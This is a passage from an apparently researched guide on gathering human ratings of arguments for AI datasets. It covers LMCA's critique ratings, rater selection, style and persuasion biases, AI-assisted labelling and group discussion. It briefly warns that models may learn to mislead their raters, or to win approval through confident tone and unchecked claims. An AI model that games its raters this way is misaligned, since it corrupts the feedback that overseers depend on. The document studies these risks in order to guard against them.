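One example is a critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like. The position under critique is that approval voting is good because it lets people vote honestly without thinking about tactics. The critic imagines Alice, who likes A and B almost equally and hates C. If C has no chance of winning, Alice does best to vote for A alone, so she has to think about tactics. Cooper gave this critique a centrality of 0.50 and a strength of 0.67, while Lukas Finnveden, another rater, gave it 0.34 and 0.94. Although these ratings differ, their products are close (0.335 and 0.320), and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35.

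The other two raters' products were lower, at about 0.28 and 0.21. The product therefore removes disagreement about how to divide up the damage, but people can still disagree about how much damage there is. Cooper and colleagues found that the division was often ambiguous, so they don't try to reconcile raters' strength and centrality scores separately, and they use only the product to compare models with people on these two scales. They still ask for both scores because this helps raters think and makes their ratings easier for others to understand.

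### Two critiques of one argument

Many philosophers hold that facts alone never imply a moral conclusion, or, in the usual phrase, that one can't infer an "ought" from an "is". One position in LMCA claims to have done it:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid. Its defender says that both premises are purely factual, since one is a description of what a person believes and the other is a claim that her beliefs are true.

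One critic objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought", but the word appears there only in a report of Aunt Dahlia's opinion. Someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations could accept that she holds this opinion, so the objection fails.

Another critic finds the "ought" in premise 2. If all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. That is a moral claim, even though the word "ought" doesn't appear in the premise. Three people rated both critiques, and the table gives their scores in the order Oesterheld, Cooper, Nguyen:

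| Rating | "Premise 1 contains an ought" | "Premise 2 is an ought claim" |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Dead weight | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 |
| Single issue | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 |
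| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.95, 1.00, 1.00 |

Both critiques begin with the same sentence and conclude that the argument doesn't get from "is" to "ought", so a rater who asked only whether the critic's conclusion was right would have to pass both or fail both. Their wording is also so similar that a model can't tell them apart by style. Claude Opus 4, a leading model in 2025, gave the bad critique an overall score of 0.9 on the grounds that premise 1 contains a hidden moral claim. This was one of its largest errors on the dataset.

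The human scores are also open to question. Two raters gave the bad critique a correctness of 0, although it correctly says that the argument is valid. Read literally, the rubric seems to make Oesterheld's 0.20 more accurate. One could also reply to the good critique that Premise 2 alone doesn't say that anybody ought to do anything, only that people have whatever obligations Aunt Dahlia believes they have. Philosophers could disagree about whether that makes it a moral claim, so there may be a real dispute even when all the raters give scores near 1.

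### Older ways of rating arguments

Researchers collected ratings of arguments long before LMCA, often to study persuasion. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 103 datasets in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*. They found that researchers were particularly interested in how effective arguments are with an audience, probably because this has practical uses and users of some online forums already rate how persuasive others are.

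Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, showed crowd workers two arguments for the same side of a debate and asked which was more convincing. They used pairs because they thought scores for single arguments would depend too much on the rater's own beliefs. In one pair, both writers wanted compulsory physical education. One said 112,000 people had died so far that year from lack of exercise, and the other said some children, especially rich ones, understood nothing except physical education. Four of five workers preferred the argument about deaths, and one of their reasons was that it used statistics.

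The instructions told workers not to judge whether claims were true, so none of them had to check the figure. This is reasonable in a study of persuasion, but a model trained on these labels could learn that an invented statistic improves an argument. The labels cost about 6.5 cents per judgement, including pilot studies and bonuses.

IBM collected several datasets for Project Debater, a system that debated people. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) asked crowd workers whether they would recommend an argument "as is" to a friend preparing a speech, whatever their own opinion. Agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.1. It rose to 0.42 when workers compared two arguments, but the study had left out pairs with similar scores on the first task. This made the comparisons easier than random pairs would have been, so the rise is weaker evidence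 for using pairs than it seems.

*A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) used the same question on a larger scale and reported a kappa of 0.12. An argument that payday loans trap people in debt because interest rates are too high received the top score of 1, while a misspelled argument for subsidising student loans received 0.05. These scores combine relevance, impact and good English. The arguments were at most 210 characters long, which leaves little room for reasoning that a rater could fault.

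Debate judges assess much longer arguments. *DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) collects the official results of university and school debates in which four teams had 15 minutes to prepare without the internet. Under their manual, judges must act as "ordinary intelligent voters" and discount specialist ideas that the speaker doesn't clearly explain. An objection that would convince a philosopher may therefore score poorly if it is too technical for a general audience. Judges also consider whether speakers fulfil the role of their speaking slot, such as clarifying the topic at the start. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) uses a simpler scale, on which raters mark how far they agree that a text is a good opening speech for its side.

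DebateBench scores can range from 50 to 100, but they average about 80 with a standard deviation of only 2.7. The models that Tiwari and colleagues tested came within five points of the judges' scores about 70% of the time, but a program that answered 80 for every speech would probably have done so more often.

The closest forerunner of LMCA may be the Argument Evaluation Test, which the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West published in 1997. A thread on an online philosophy forum, *How to test rationality?*, describes the test's 23 items. In each, a man called Dale gives a reason for a belief, a critic objects, and Dale replies. Test takers assume that the stated facts are correct and rate Dale's reply from 1 (very weak) to 4 (very strong).

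In one item, Dale wants the government to finish developing a jet engine that could save $1.5 billion over ten years. The critic points out that finishing it will cost more than $2 billion. Dale replies that the government has already spent $4 billion, which it would be foolish to waste. The answer key is the median rating of eight experts, which was 1.5 for this item. Test-takers rated it 1.93 on average, according to the original paper, as quoted in *How to test rationality?*.

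The person who started the thread thinks the answer should be 1, because the $4 billion is gone whatever happens and finishing the engine would lose at least another half a billion. He compares the key to a mathematics test in which the correct answers are the average of ten mathematicians' answers. Another participant defends Dale by suggesting that he might lose his job if the project is cancelled, but the item doesn't mention this, and LMCA's rule of literal reading would exclude it.

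The objection to the key seems right for this item, because there is an argument that should change the experts' minds. The objection is less serious for the test's actual purpose, which Muenchow, Richter and colleagues describe as measuring belief bias, the effect of a conclusion's believability on how people judge an argument. Evans, Barston and Pollard found this effect with syllogisms. Small errors in the key matter less for comparing people than for training a model on the answers. LMCA's key is also expert opinion, but its raters can revise a score when someone shows them what they missed.

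| Ratings | Size | Raters per item | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habernal and Gurevych | 16,927 pairs | 5 crowd workers | More convincing than the other argument |
| Toledo and colleagues | 6,257 arguments, about 14,000 pairs | 15–17 crowd workers | Fit to use in a speech, or better than the other argument |
| Gretz and colleagues | 30,497 arguments | 10 crowd workers | Fit to use in a speech |
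| DebateBench | 256 speeches in 32 debates | Official debate judges | A good performance in that debate |
| Stanovich and West | 23 replies | 8 experts | A strong reply to the critic |
| LMCA | 1,461 critiques | Usually 1 specialist, sometimes up to 6 | Serious damage to the position |

A developer who wants a model to write winning speeches could use several of these. LMCA is the best match for a model that has to find the flaw in an argument, because its rubric separates how much a critique weakens the argument from how well the critique reads.

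### The limits of LMCA

LMCA's ratings come mostly from one person, Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques. The other raters contributed fewer than 700 ratings between them, so more than half of the critiques have only one rater. If Cooper consistently undervalues some kind of argument, a model that copies this mistake will score better than one that avoids it. The critiques with several raters can reveal this bias only if the other raters don't share it.

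Another problem is that a critique's quality correlates with its source. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the team's own long ones are almost always strong. A model could therefore do fairly well by recognising the writing style, much as a classifier can pick out TruthfulQA's true answers by their wording. Hiding the source from raters doesn't fully protect the labels, because they can often tell when a model wrote something and may mark it down without meaning to.

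Models can also make the opposite mistake and rate bad critiques highly. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, which describes a judge model trained on LMCA, examined 100 critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower. Before training, the model rated 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones at 0.9 or higher. Fluent prose may have raised its ratings. But the LMCA team had used judge models to select the model-written critiques, so these may have been harder for any judge model to recognise as bad.

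More critiques like the two about Aunt Dahlia would help, because a model has to follow the reasoning to tell them apart. The 2025 draft had few positions with a good range of strong and weak critiques. Only 279 of its 442 positions had more than one rated critique, and many had only bad critiques.

LMCA isn't public. According to Epoch AI, which publishes models' scores on it, researchers have to request access from Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation whose staff created it. This makes the answers less likely to end up in a model's training data and spoil the test, but it also makes it hard for a sceptical philosopher to check and challenge the ratings. Outsiders have still used it. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tested models on it before and after teaching them to avoid risk, and found their conceptual reasoning largely unchanged.

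## Choosing raters and limiting their biases

One specialist rated nearly all of LMCA, while about 2,500 crowd workers wrote SNLI. To choose between these approaches, a developer needs to know how much expertise improves accuracy. The best evidence comes from studies in which different groups labelled the same items.

### Crowd workers, students and experts

Expertise matters most when a task needs a rare skill, such as formal logic. In FOLIO, students untrained in logic did far worse than people who knew it.

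Crowd workers can also do badly at tasks that anyone could do with enough time. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowd workers look for errors in language models' answers, then labelled some of the answers themselves. The researchers found factual errors in 20.3% of ordinary answers, while the crowd reported them in only 4.3%. The researchers had told workers to check facts on Google or Wikipedia. But workers earned 60 pence for checking two answers for seven kinds of error, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took them less than three minutes, which is hardly enough time to look up every fact.

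A majority vote is a poor way to catch hard-to-spot errors. If one worker in four looks up a date and finds that it is wrong, the other three outvote her. JSFactCheckBench uses a rule that suits such errors better, in which a rater who finds evidence overrides colleagues who found none.

Arguments usually have no answer key, so studies compare the groups of raters with one another. Romberg and colleagues compared three groups' ratings of 304 online debate arguments on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). The experts had developed the rating scheme, and the students were new to the study of arguments. The table gives the agreement within each group (alpha) and the average gap between the group's mean score for an argument and the experts' mean score.

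| Group | People | Agreement on cogency | Agreement on overall quality | Gap from experts, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3 | 0.37 | 0.44 | – |
| Students | 108 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Crowd workers | 102 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.43 |

One crowd worker's rating of an argument is close to noise, but the crowd's average ratings followed the same general trend as the experts', presumably because averaging removes much of the noise. The students agreed with one another more than the crowd workers did, but their average ratings had almost no relation to the experts'. Students are therefore not a safe compromise between crowd workers and experts, at least without training.

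The experts' lead may be partly because they designed the scheme. On another dataset in the same comparison, agreement on cogency was 0.18 among experts and 0.16 among crowd workers. Expertise also does not guarantee accuracy. Huang and colleagues' PhD-level specialists missed many of the errors planted in reports from their own fields when they worked alone.

Cost and speed are harder to compare because the figures come from different tasks. Hosking and colleagues' error checks cost 30 pence per answer. If an LMCA specialist earned £30 an hour, a ten-minute rating would cost £5, about as much as 17 of those checks. Combining 17 workers' labels will average out many careless errors, but if most of the workers make the same mistake, the extra labels only make the wrong answer look more certain. Crowds make sense for short items that need no special knowledge, and specialists for items that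 a typical worker would get wrong.

### A selection procedure

A developer can start with a screening test of items whose answers are beyond dispute. Suppose candidates mark 20 arguments as valid or invalid and need 16 right answers to pass. If a candidate gets each item right with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(pass) = Σ C(20, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 16 to 20

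where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k items the candidate gets right.

| Candidate's accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

The choice of items matters as much as the pass mark. Because of belief bias, some candidates will judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion. If believable conclusions are equally common in valid and invalid arguments, these candidates will score about 10 out of 20. But if most of the valid arguments have believable conclusions and most of the invalid ones don't, they may pass easily. Arguments whose validity is disputed, such as McGee's, don't belong in the test.

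For critiques of philosophical positions, the test can use pairs on which specialists agree and can explain why, like the two about Aunt Dahlia. Candidates should also explain their scores, since a correct score based on faulty reasoning is a bad sign.

The next step is a pilot to find unclear instructions, as was done for the Open Proof Corpus. Dekoninck and colleagues had personally contacted every judge to check their qualifications and motivation, and they did not assign undergraduate problems to judges without the right background. A developer who is unsure whether to hire specialists can also have specialists and non-specialists label the same hundred items in the pilot.

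About a quarter of candidates who are right only 70% of the time pass the screening test, so the real work should include hidden items with known answers. If one item in ten is a check, a rater answers another 20 checks in the next 200 items. With the same pass mark, only about 6% of these candidates would pass both rounds. Hidden items also catch raters whose standards drift, as the standards of Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan's raters did after their seminar.

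Items used to check raters have to be hard enough to show whether a rater has the ability and time to do the task, which an attention check can't show. Hosking and colleagues included answers that belonged to a different question, and workers rated the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time. The workers were evidently paying attention, but they still missed most of the factual errors.

The answers to the checks also need a better source than the raters' majority opinion. Romberg and colleagues found three datasets whose makers had excluded raters for disagreeing with the others, and they criticise this for treating diversity as error. It can also make the labels less accurate, because if four of five raters wrongly accept the duck argument, the rule removes the only one who got it right.

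Finally, raters should be able to abstain, as the proof judges could, instead of guessing. They should be paid the same when they abstain, or they will rarely do it. If raters often abstain on one subject, the developer should find a specialist in it.

### Confident answers and long ones

Even raters who pass every check may respond to the style of a text. Hosking and colleagues tested this by giving the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. They left out refusals to answer, and compared how often the crowd and the researchers found factual errors:

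| Style of answer | Crowd | Researchers | Crowd's rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, while the crowd found the fewest there. A model trained on the crowd's labels would learn that sounding certain is a way to be right. The percentages are rough because the researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style and could also see the style. Still, the error rate the crowd reported moved in the opposite direction from the researchers', which is hard to explain by lack of time alone.

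Workers' judgements of one quality also affected their judgements of others. When an answer belonged to a different question, they correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to call it factually wrong. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an overall impression first, which then influences their other ratings. This is a reason to be cautious about rubrics with several scales, since seven scores from one rater may contain much less information than seven independent judgements.

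A later experiment suggests that careful raters can resist the influence of style. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of biases in judge models, three computer science graduates compared 250 pairs of answers for each kind of superficial change. Four of these kinds left the body of the answer unchanged. The graduates rated each pair on factual consistency, logic, completeness and overall quality, and their average ratings stayed within 0.3 points of "equivalent" on a five-point scale. But they could notice that the content was the same because they saw both versions, while an ordinary rater sees only the confident one. The result is therefore a good argument for using paired items with matched content, but weaker evidence that raters of single texts can resist style.

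Raters now also face models that are more persuasive than expert humans. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems and people tried to change others' views on British policy in text conversations. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale relative to a neutral chat, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

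The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion, which is a different explanation from the one the 2023 experiment suggests. The AI made about 37 such claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. The AI systems used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders, but also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences didn't reduce their advantage.

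The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could also barely tell when they were hearing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. These people were having a conversation and hadn't been told to check anything, so a rater with a rubric and a search engine should do better. But the volume of claims is still a problem, since checking 37 claims would cost nearly $280 at JSFactCheckBench's $7.50 per claim. The problem will get worse if models learn during training to mislead their raters.

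A developer can reduce the problem by limiting the length of critiques, or by having raters first write down the one or two claims on which the argument depends. Raters can then spend their time checking those claims instead of being impressed by the rest.

### Does philosophical training protect judgement?

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012) tested whether professional philosophers are less easily swayed than other academics and people outside universities by the order in which they see moral scenarios. One pair of scenarios came from the trolley problem. People who first consider pushing a man in front of the trolley tend to judge diverting it more harshly than people who consider the diversion first.

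The order of the cases affected philosophers about as much as everyone else. It also changed which general principles they later endorsed, including the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause it as a means. Philosophers have debated this doctrine for centuries, and many of those in the study must have known the cases well.

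In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions that would remove the effect. It persisted when they made some participants wait and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case. It also persisted among philosophers who reported expertise on the issue or a stable opinion about it. Philosophers were also as susceptible as other academics to framing. Their choice between two public health programmes depended on whether the description counted the people saved or the people who would die.

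The natural reply is that judging an argument's quality differs from giving a moral verdict on a case. A philosopher may have little more than a reaction to go on when deciding whether pushing the man is wrong. But they can decide whether Aunt Dahlia's second premise contains a moral claim by working out what it implies, and they can explain the answer to a colleague. Training plausibly improves this second skill without making moral reactions more stable. FOLIO's results are consistent with this explanation, although its two groups differed in more than their knowledge of logic.

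The reply works well for arguments whose merit depends on their logic, but much less well for arguments that rest on an imagined case, such as the comparison between someone born without legs and someone whose government removed them. The strength of such a critique depends on how compelling the case feels, and the order of presentation could change that. The effect of order on general principles is also a problem for the reply, because deciding whether to accept a principle is close to what raters do when they weigh an argument for it.

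LMCA would be well suited to settling this question. Cooper and colleagues normally show raters all the critiques of one position, one after another. Half of a panel could see them in reverse order. If the two halves' scores differ only for critiques that appeal to intuition, the reply is right about the other critiques. Until someone runs this test, philosophical training is a good reason to trust a rater's analysis, but not to assume that their intuitions are stable.

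### AI help for raters

Help from a model could save experts time, but it may also lead them to copy the model's labels. The Open Proof Corpus used such help cautiously. After the judges had graded several hundred proofs, they began to see a summary from OpenAI's o4-mini that listed possible gaps in each proof. The model was instructed not to give a verdict. Judges said the summaries made them faster and better at finding errors.

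To check for bias, Dekoninck and colleagues measured how often the judges' verdicts matched o4-mini's before and after the summaries appeared. The rate did not change significantly. It would probably have risen sharply if the judges were simply adopting the model's opinion, so that explanation is unlikely.

The test doesn't rule out a smaller influence. The judges weren't randomly assigned to work with or without summaries, and the team was adjusting the mix of problems throughout. If harder problems lowered agreement by three percentage points while deference to the summaries raised it by three, the rate would look unchanged. The test also doesn't cover errors that the model missed. A judge who has just checked five listed gaps may stop looking for a sixth, and the judge and the model would then both pass a faulty proof. Randomly assigning judges and including proofs with planted errors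 that the summaries omit would test this influence directly. As a precaution, the team withheld the summaries in experiments where o4-mini selected the proofs.

Raters readily adopt labels that a model suggests. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowd workers tagged excerpts from community discussions with themes such as mistrust of vaccines. Without help, majority votes among five workers produced 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. When workers saw GPT-4's suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Telling workers that the tags came from an AI made little difference.

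The workers saved no time, but they mostly felt more confident. They failed simple comprehension questions no more often than before, so ordinary quality checks would not have revealed the change. Agreement between workers also became a misleading sign of quality, because people who copy the same suggestion agree with one another. When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels to test GPT-4, its F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although the model had not changed. The themes had no established right answers, so some suggestions may have improved the labels, but a developer can't use such labels to measure how good the model is.

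In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas emission figures that an AI had supposedly read from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew the right answers. Participants caught 82% of errors in digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission, and an invalid step in an argument is more like these errors than the others.

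Every participant saw AI suggestions, so the low figure may reflect the difficulty of the rules more than trust in the AI. People with a favourable view of AI overlooked more errors than sceptics did, which is better evidence of trust. Neither offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants nor showing people three wrong suggestions at the start made a difference.

Participants accepted more suggestions when rejecting one took more effort. Those who had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy hardly changed. A form that asks for an explanation only when a rater marks an argument invalid will probably produce too many "valid" labels. Dekoninck and colleagues avoided this by requiring a reason for every verdict.

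Some raters also use AI without saying so. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33–46% of the crowd workers on a summarising task had used a language model. That figure is now old and comes from a writing task, where copying saves the most effort, but models can now operate a browser and complete a whole labelling job.

Researchers have begun to set traps for such agents. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) put a button on each task page that browser agents could see but people couldn't. They also hid keywords in the page so they could later search for them in the conversation logs. After these and other checks, they replaced ten participants for automated or careless work. These traps catch agents that read the page, but they can't detect a person who retypes an argument into a chatbot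 on their phone.

Hidden items with known answers do little to catch raters who rely on a model, because a strong model will pass them. Items that current models get wrong and competent people get right are more useful. Claude Opus 4 gave the bad critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument a high score, so that item would have been a good trap in 2025, though such items become harder to find with each new generation of models. Developers can also watch for raters whose labels match a particular model's far more closely than their colleagues' labels do. A close match is reason to talk to the rater, but it doesn't prove they used the model, since a good rater and a good model should often agree.

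### Measures with evidence behind them

Developers should hide an item's author from raters, because what people are told about a source can affect their ratings. Morabito and colleagues had 162 people work with language models after reading a description that was accurate, too flattering or too modest. Before starting, people given a flattering description rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, against 4.79 for those given a modest one. After three tasks the gap had narrowed but not closed, even though the description had no effect on the quality of the work. These were ratings of whole models, and the effect may be smaller for a single argument, which gives a rater more to examine, but there is little reason to take the risk. Developers should also hide earlier scores and any tags that hint at quality. LMCA's makers removed tags from view for this reason. Raters will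 still recognise some model-written prose, so it helps to rewrite items in a common style where this doesn't change the argument.

**Randomising the order.** Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results imply that a fixed order can push every rater in the same direction, and that telling raters to think harder won't prevent it. Giving each rater a different order stops the effect from accumulating in the average, though it can still affect individual scores. This requires several raters per item. With a single rater, randomising still helps, but only by turning a consistent bias into noise across the dataset. Developers should store the order so that they can measure its influence.

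**Rating before seeing AI output.** Schroeder and colleagues' experiment shows how far labels can move when raters see an AI's suggestion before making their own judgment. A rater who has already recorded a score and a reason has something to compare the suggestion with. Cooper rated a test set of 52 critiques, then rechecked most of her ratings with the best judge models' ratings at hand. Her average distance from the panel's final ratings fell from 0.123 to 0.077, but she felt that the second look had helped far more than the models had. Nobody rechecked the same critiques without the models' ratings, so her impression is the only evidence of which helped more. If the dataset keeps both scores, a developer can count how often raters changed their scores after seeing the AI's output and, on items with known answers, how often the new score was worse.

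## Having raters discuss their judgements

Cooper's second look at her own ratings suggests that raters can correct many slips alone. They have more trouble noticing a reading of the text that never occurred to them, which colleagues who read it differently can point out. But colleagues can also keep pressing a rater until she agrees with them. A developer who wants better labels, not just more uniform ones, has to arrange the discussion so that raters change their scores only when they hear a good reason.

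### A procedure for a panel

Suppose three raters judge the critique that the first premise about Aunt Dahlia already contains an "ought". Two of them give it overall scores of 0 and 0.1, and the third, Ben, gives it 0.9. A panel could handle this in five steps:

1. Each rater scores the critique without seeing the other scores and writes down the main reason. Ben writes that premise 1 contains a hidden moral claim.
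2. A coordinator picks out the items with large gaps, for instance more than 0.3 between two overall scores. For a label such as "valid", any difference counts.
3. The raters exchange reasons. One of Ben's colleagues points out that premise 1 only reports Aunt Dahlia's opinion.
4. Each rater decides privately whether to revise, and explains any change. Ben lowers his score to 0.05 because he had mistaken a report of a belief for an endorsement of it. If his only reason were that two people disagreed with him, he would have to keep the 0.9.
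5. The dataset stores both of Ben's scores, with his reasons.

The scores raters give before a discussion remain useful because they are the only independent ones. The raters' agreement afterwards is partly a result of the discussion.

Limiting discussion to large gaps saves time and focuses discussion where it is likely to help. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, groups reason better when their members share a goal but disagree about something. But a single cut-off is crude. Cooper and colleagues found that differences of less than 0.3 in the middle of the strength scale sometimes had no concrete reason behind them. Near the ends of the scale, even a difference between 0.01 and 0.1 usually came from a clear consideration or a different reading of the text, so a developer could use a smaller cut-off near the ends.

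Several recent AI datasets, such as ProofBench and the Italian fallacy dataset, use parts of this procedure. LMCA also measured how much a panel's ratings changed.

### The LMCA rating test

Cooper and colleagues took a random sample of 52 critiques of 19 positions. Cooper, Oesterheld, Nguyen and Kastner rated all 52, while Lukas Gloor rated the first 43 and Lukas Finnveden the first 23. Nobody saw anyone else's ratings at this stage. Cooper didn't know which critiques belonged to the test, but the others usually did, which may have made them more careful.

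The raters then discussed and revised their ratings, in two meetings totalling seven to eight hours and also in writing. They were told to revise because of considerations about the texts, and never only because others disagreed. The table shows how far the ratings lay from the average of the panel's final ratings, where 0 is a perfect match. Each range runs from the closest rater to the furthest.

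| | All 52 critiques | Critiques that all six people rated |
|---|---|---|
| Initial ratings | 0.081–0.127 | 0.064–0.149 |
| Final ratings | 0.058–0.069 | 0.044–0.065 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 | 0.153 |

Most of the large initial disagreements came from different readings of a text or from different views about how much detail a critic has to supply. Large disagreements about correctness were usually easy to resolve, because someone had misjudged by eye what share of the claims was true. After discussion, the raters reduced nearly all the large disagreements to a difference of 0.3 or less between any two people. Three remained large: one about how to read a text, one about an intuition, and one about whether the position had already allowed for the objection.

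These figures show that the raters converged, but they can't show whether they became more accurate, because the final average consists of their own revised scores. Suppose four raters give a critique 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, and the last one persuades the others to change their scores to 0.8. All four final scores match the average, and the persuasive rater appears to have been right from the start. The numbers would be the same whether the critique deserved 0.8 or 0.1. The comparison with GPT-5 also somewhat favours the raters, because only their scores counted towards the average.

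Not all of the change came from discussion. Cooper had rechecked her ratings before the meetings, and this accounts for at least 70% of her total improvement on this measure. She had made many of her first ratings under older versions of the rubric, so she probably had more to correct than the others. Still, developers should try having raters recheck their own ratings before paying for a meeting.

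### Groups that solve logic problems

Only tasks with known answers can show whether discussion makes people more accurate. The best-known example is the psychologist Peter Wason's card problem. People see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose the 4, which can't break the rule.

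Moshman and Geil (1998) had people discuss this problem in small groups, and 70–80% of them solved it, compared with 10–20% of people working alone. In six studies on the same problem, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found that most people, including specialists, underestimate how much discussion helps (*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*).

There are two explanations for such results. The member with the right answer may convince the others with a good argument, or the most confident member may get their way and happen to be right. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, compared them using this problem:

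1. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick.
2. Paul is married, but Patrick is not.
3. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person?

The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at the unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't, the married Paul is looking at her. Most people answer that one can't tell, because nobody knows whether Linda is married.

In one experiment, students solved the problem alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had found the right answer alone, and all 11 groups adopted it. In five of these, a single person convinced peers who all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the member with the right answer was not the most confident.

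The researchers left out one more group, which had rejected a member's correct answer because it thought a widower may be neither "married" nor "not married". The objection to the wording was reasonable, and it shows that people can disagree about how to interpret even a logic problem.

In another experiment, instead of listening to a speaker, people read a short printed argument against their own answer, written by another participant. Of the 166 who had given the usual wrong answer, 39% switched to the right one, while none of the 19 who had been right switched. Trouche and colleagues then asked other people whether a married person was looking at another *married* person, which made "one can't tell" the correct answer. The argument for "yes" had the same wording as before but was no longer valid, and it misled only one of 26 people.

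This is strong evidence that people can respond to the quality of an argument when the answer can be demonstrated in two sentences. The critiques of Aunt Dahlia's argument can be demonstrated this briefly, and so can the answers to many disputes about validity. The evidence is much less informative about critiques that rest on an intuition, because no rater can demonstrate an intuition to the others.

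People can also accept an answer without understanding it. After the group discussions, 63% of the students had the right answer to the first problem, but only 39% solved two similar problems on their own. That is a good reason to ask raters to explain every revised label.

### Crowd workers who argue

Labelling projects have also used argument among paid strangers. *MicroTalk* (Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues, 2016) had crowd workers judge whether a sentence implies that a person lived in a certain place. Under the task's tricky rules, workers may infer that presidents have lived in the countries they govern, but not that people live where they work.

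Workers in MicroTalk never meet. Each worker answers the question and may have to write a justification. If an earlier worker has justified the opposite answer, the new worker reads that argument and can change their mind. In one test, workers who had to complete all these steps were 71% accurate, compared with 59% for workers who only answered. The first group had reached 66% before reading any counterarguments, so having to write a reason may explain more than half of the gain. This supports asking for reasons with the first rating, even if no discussion follows.

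Argument also gave more accurate answers for the same spending per question. MicroTalk reached 84% accuracy, compared with 58% for a simple majority vote and 64% for a statistical method that gives more weight to reliable workers. Adding votes stopped helping after three or four workers, because most people got the hard sentences wrong. Argument gives a worker in the minority a chance to change the result.

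In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) replaced the stored arguments with live chat between two workers who disagreed. They first trained workers to recognise a good justification, and gave each labelling rule a short name that workers could cite. On 23 questions like MicroTalk's, chat raised the average worker's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the researchers' version of MicroTalk. After reading the transcripts, the researchers attributed 79% of the changed answers to an argument and 18% to a better understanding of the rules.

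Chat also raised accuracy on word puzzles with many possible answers, from 66.7% to 98.8%. In a simple example, workers look for a word related to "suit" or "tie" but not to "corporation" or "speed". The answer is "card". "Business" fails because it is related to "corporation", and "knot" fails because it is a unit of speed.

That result comes from 12 workers and seven puzzles, and the workers earned a bonus for ending a discussion with the right answer. Each worker had about six discussions, and some repeated an argument they had heard in an earlier one. This is a good way to spread a correct answer, but it makes 12 matching labels at the end much weaker evidence than 12 independent ones.

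### Which disagreements discussion can settle

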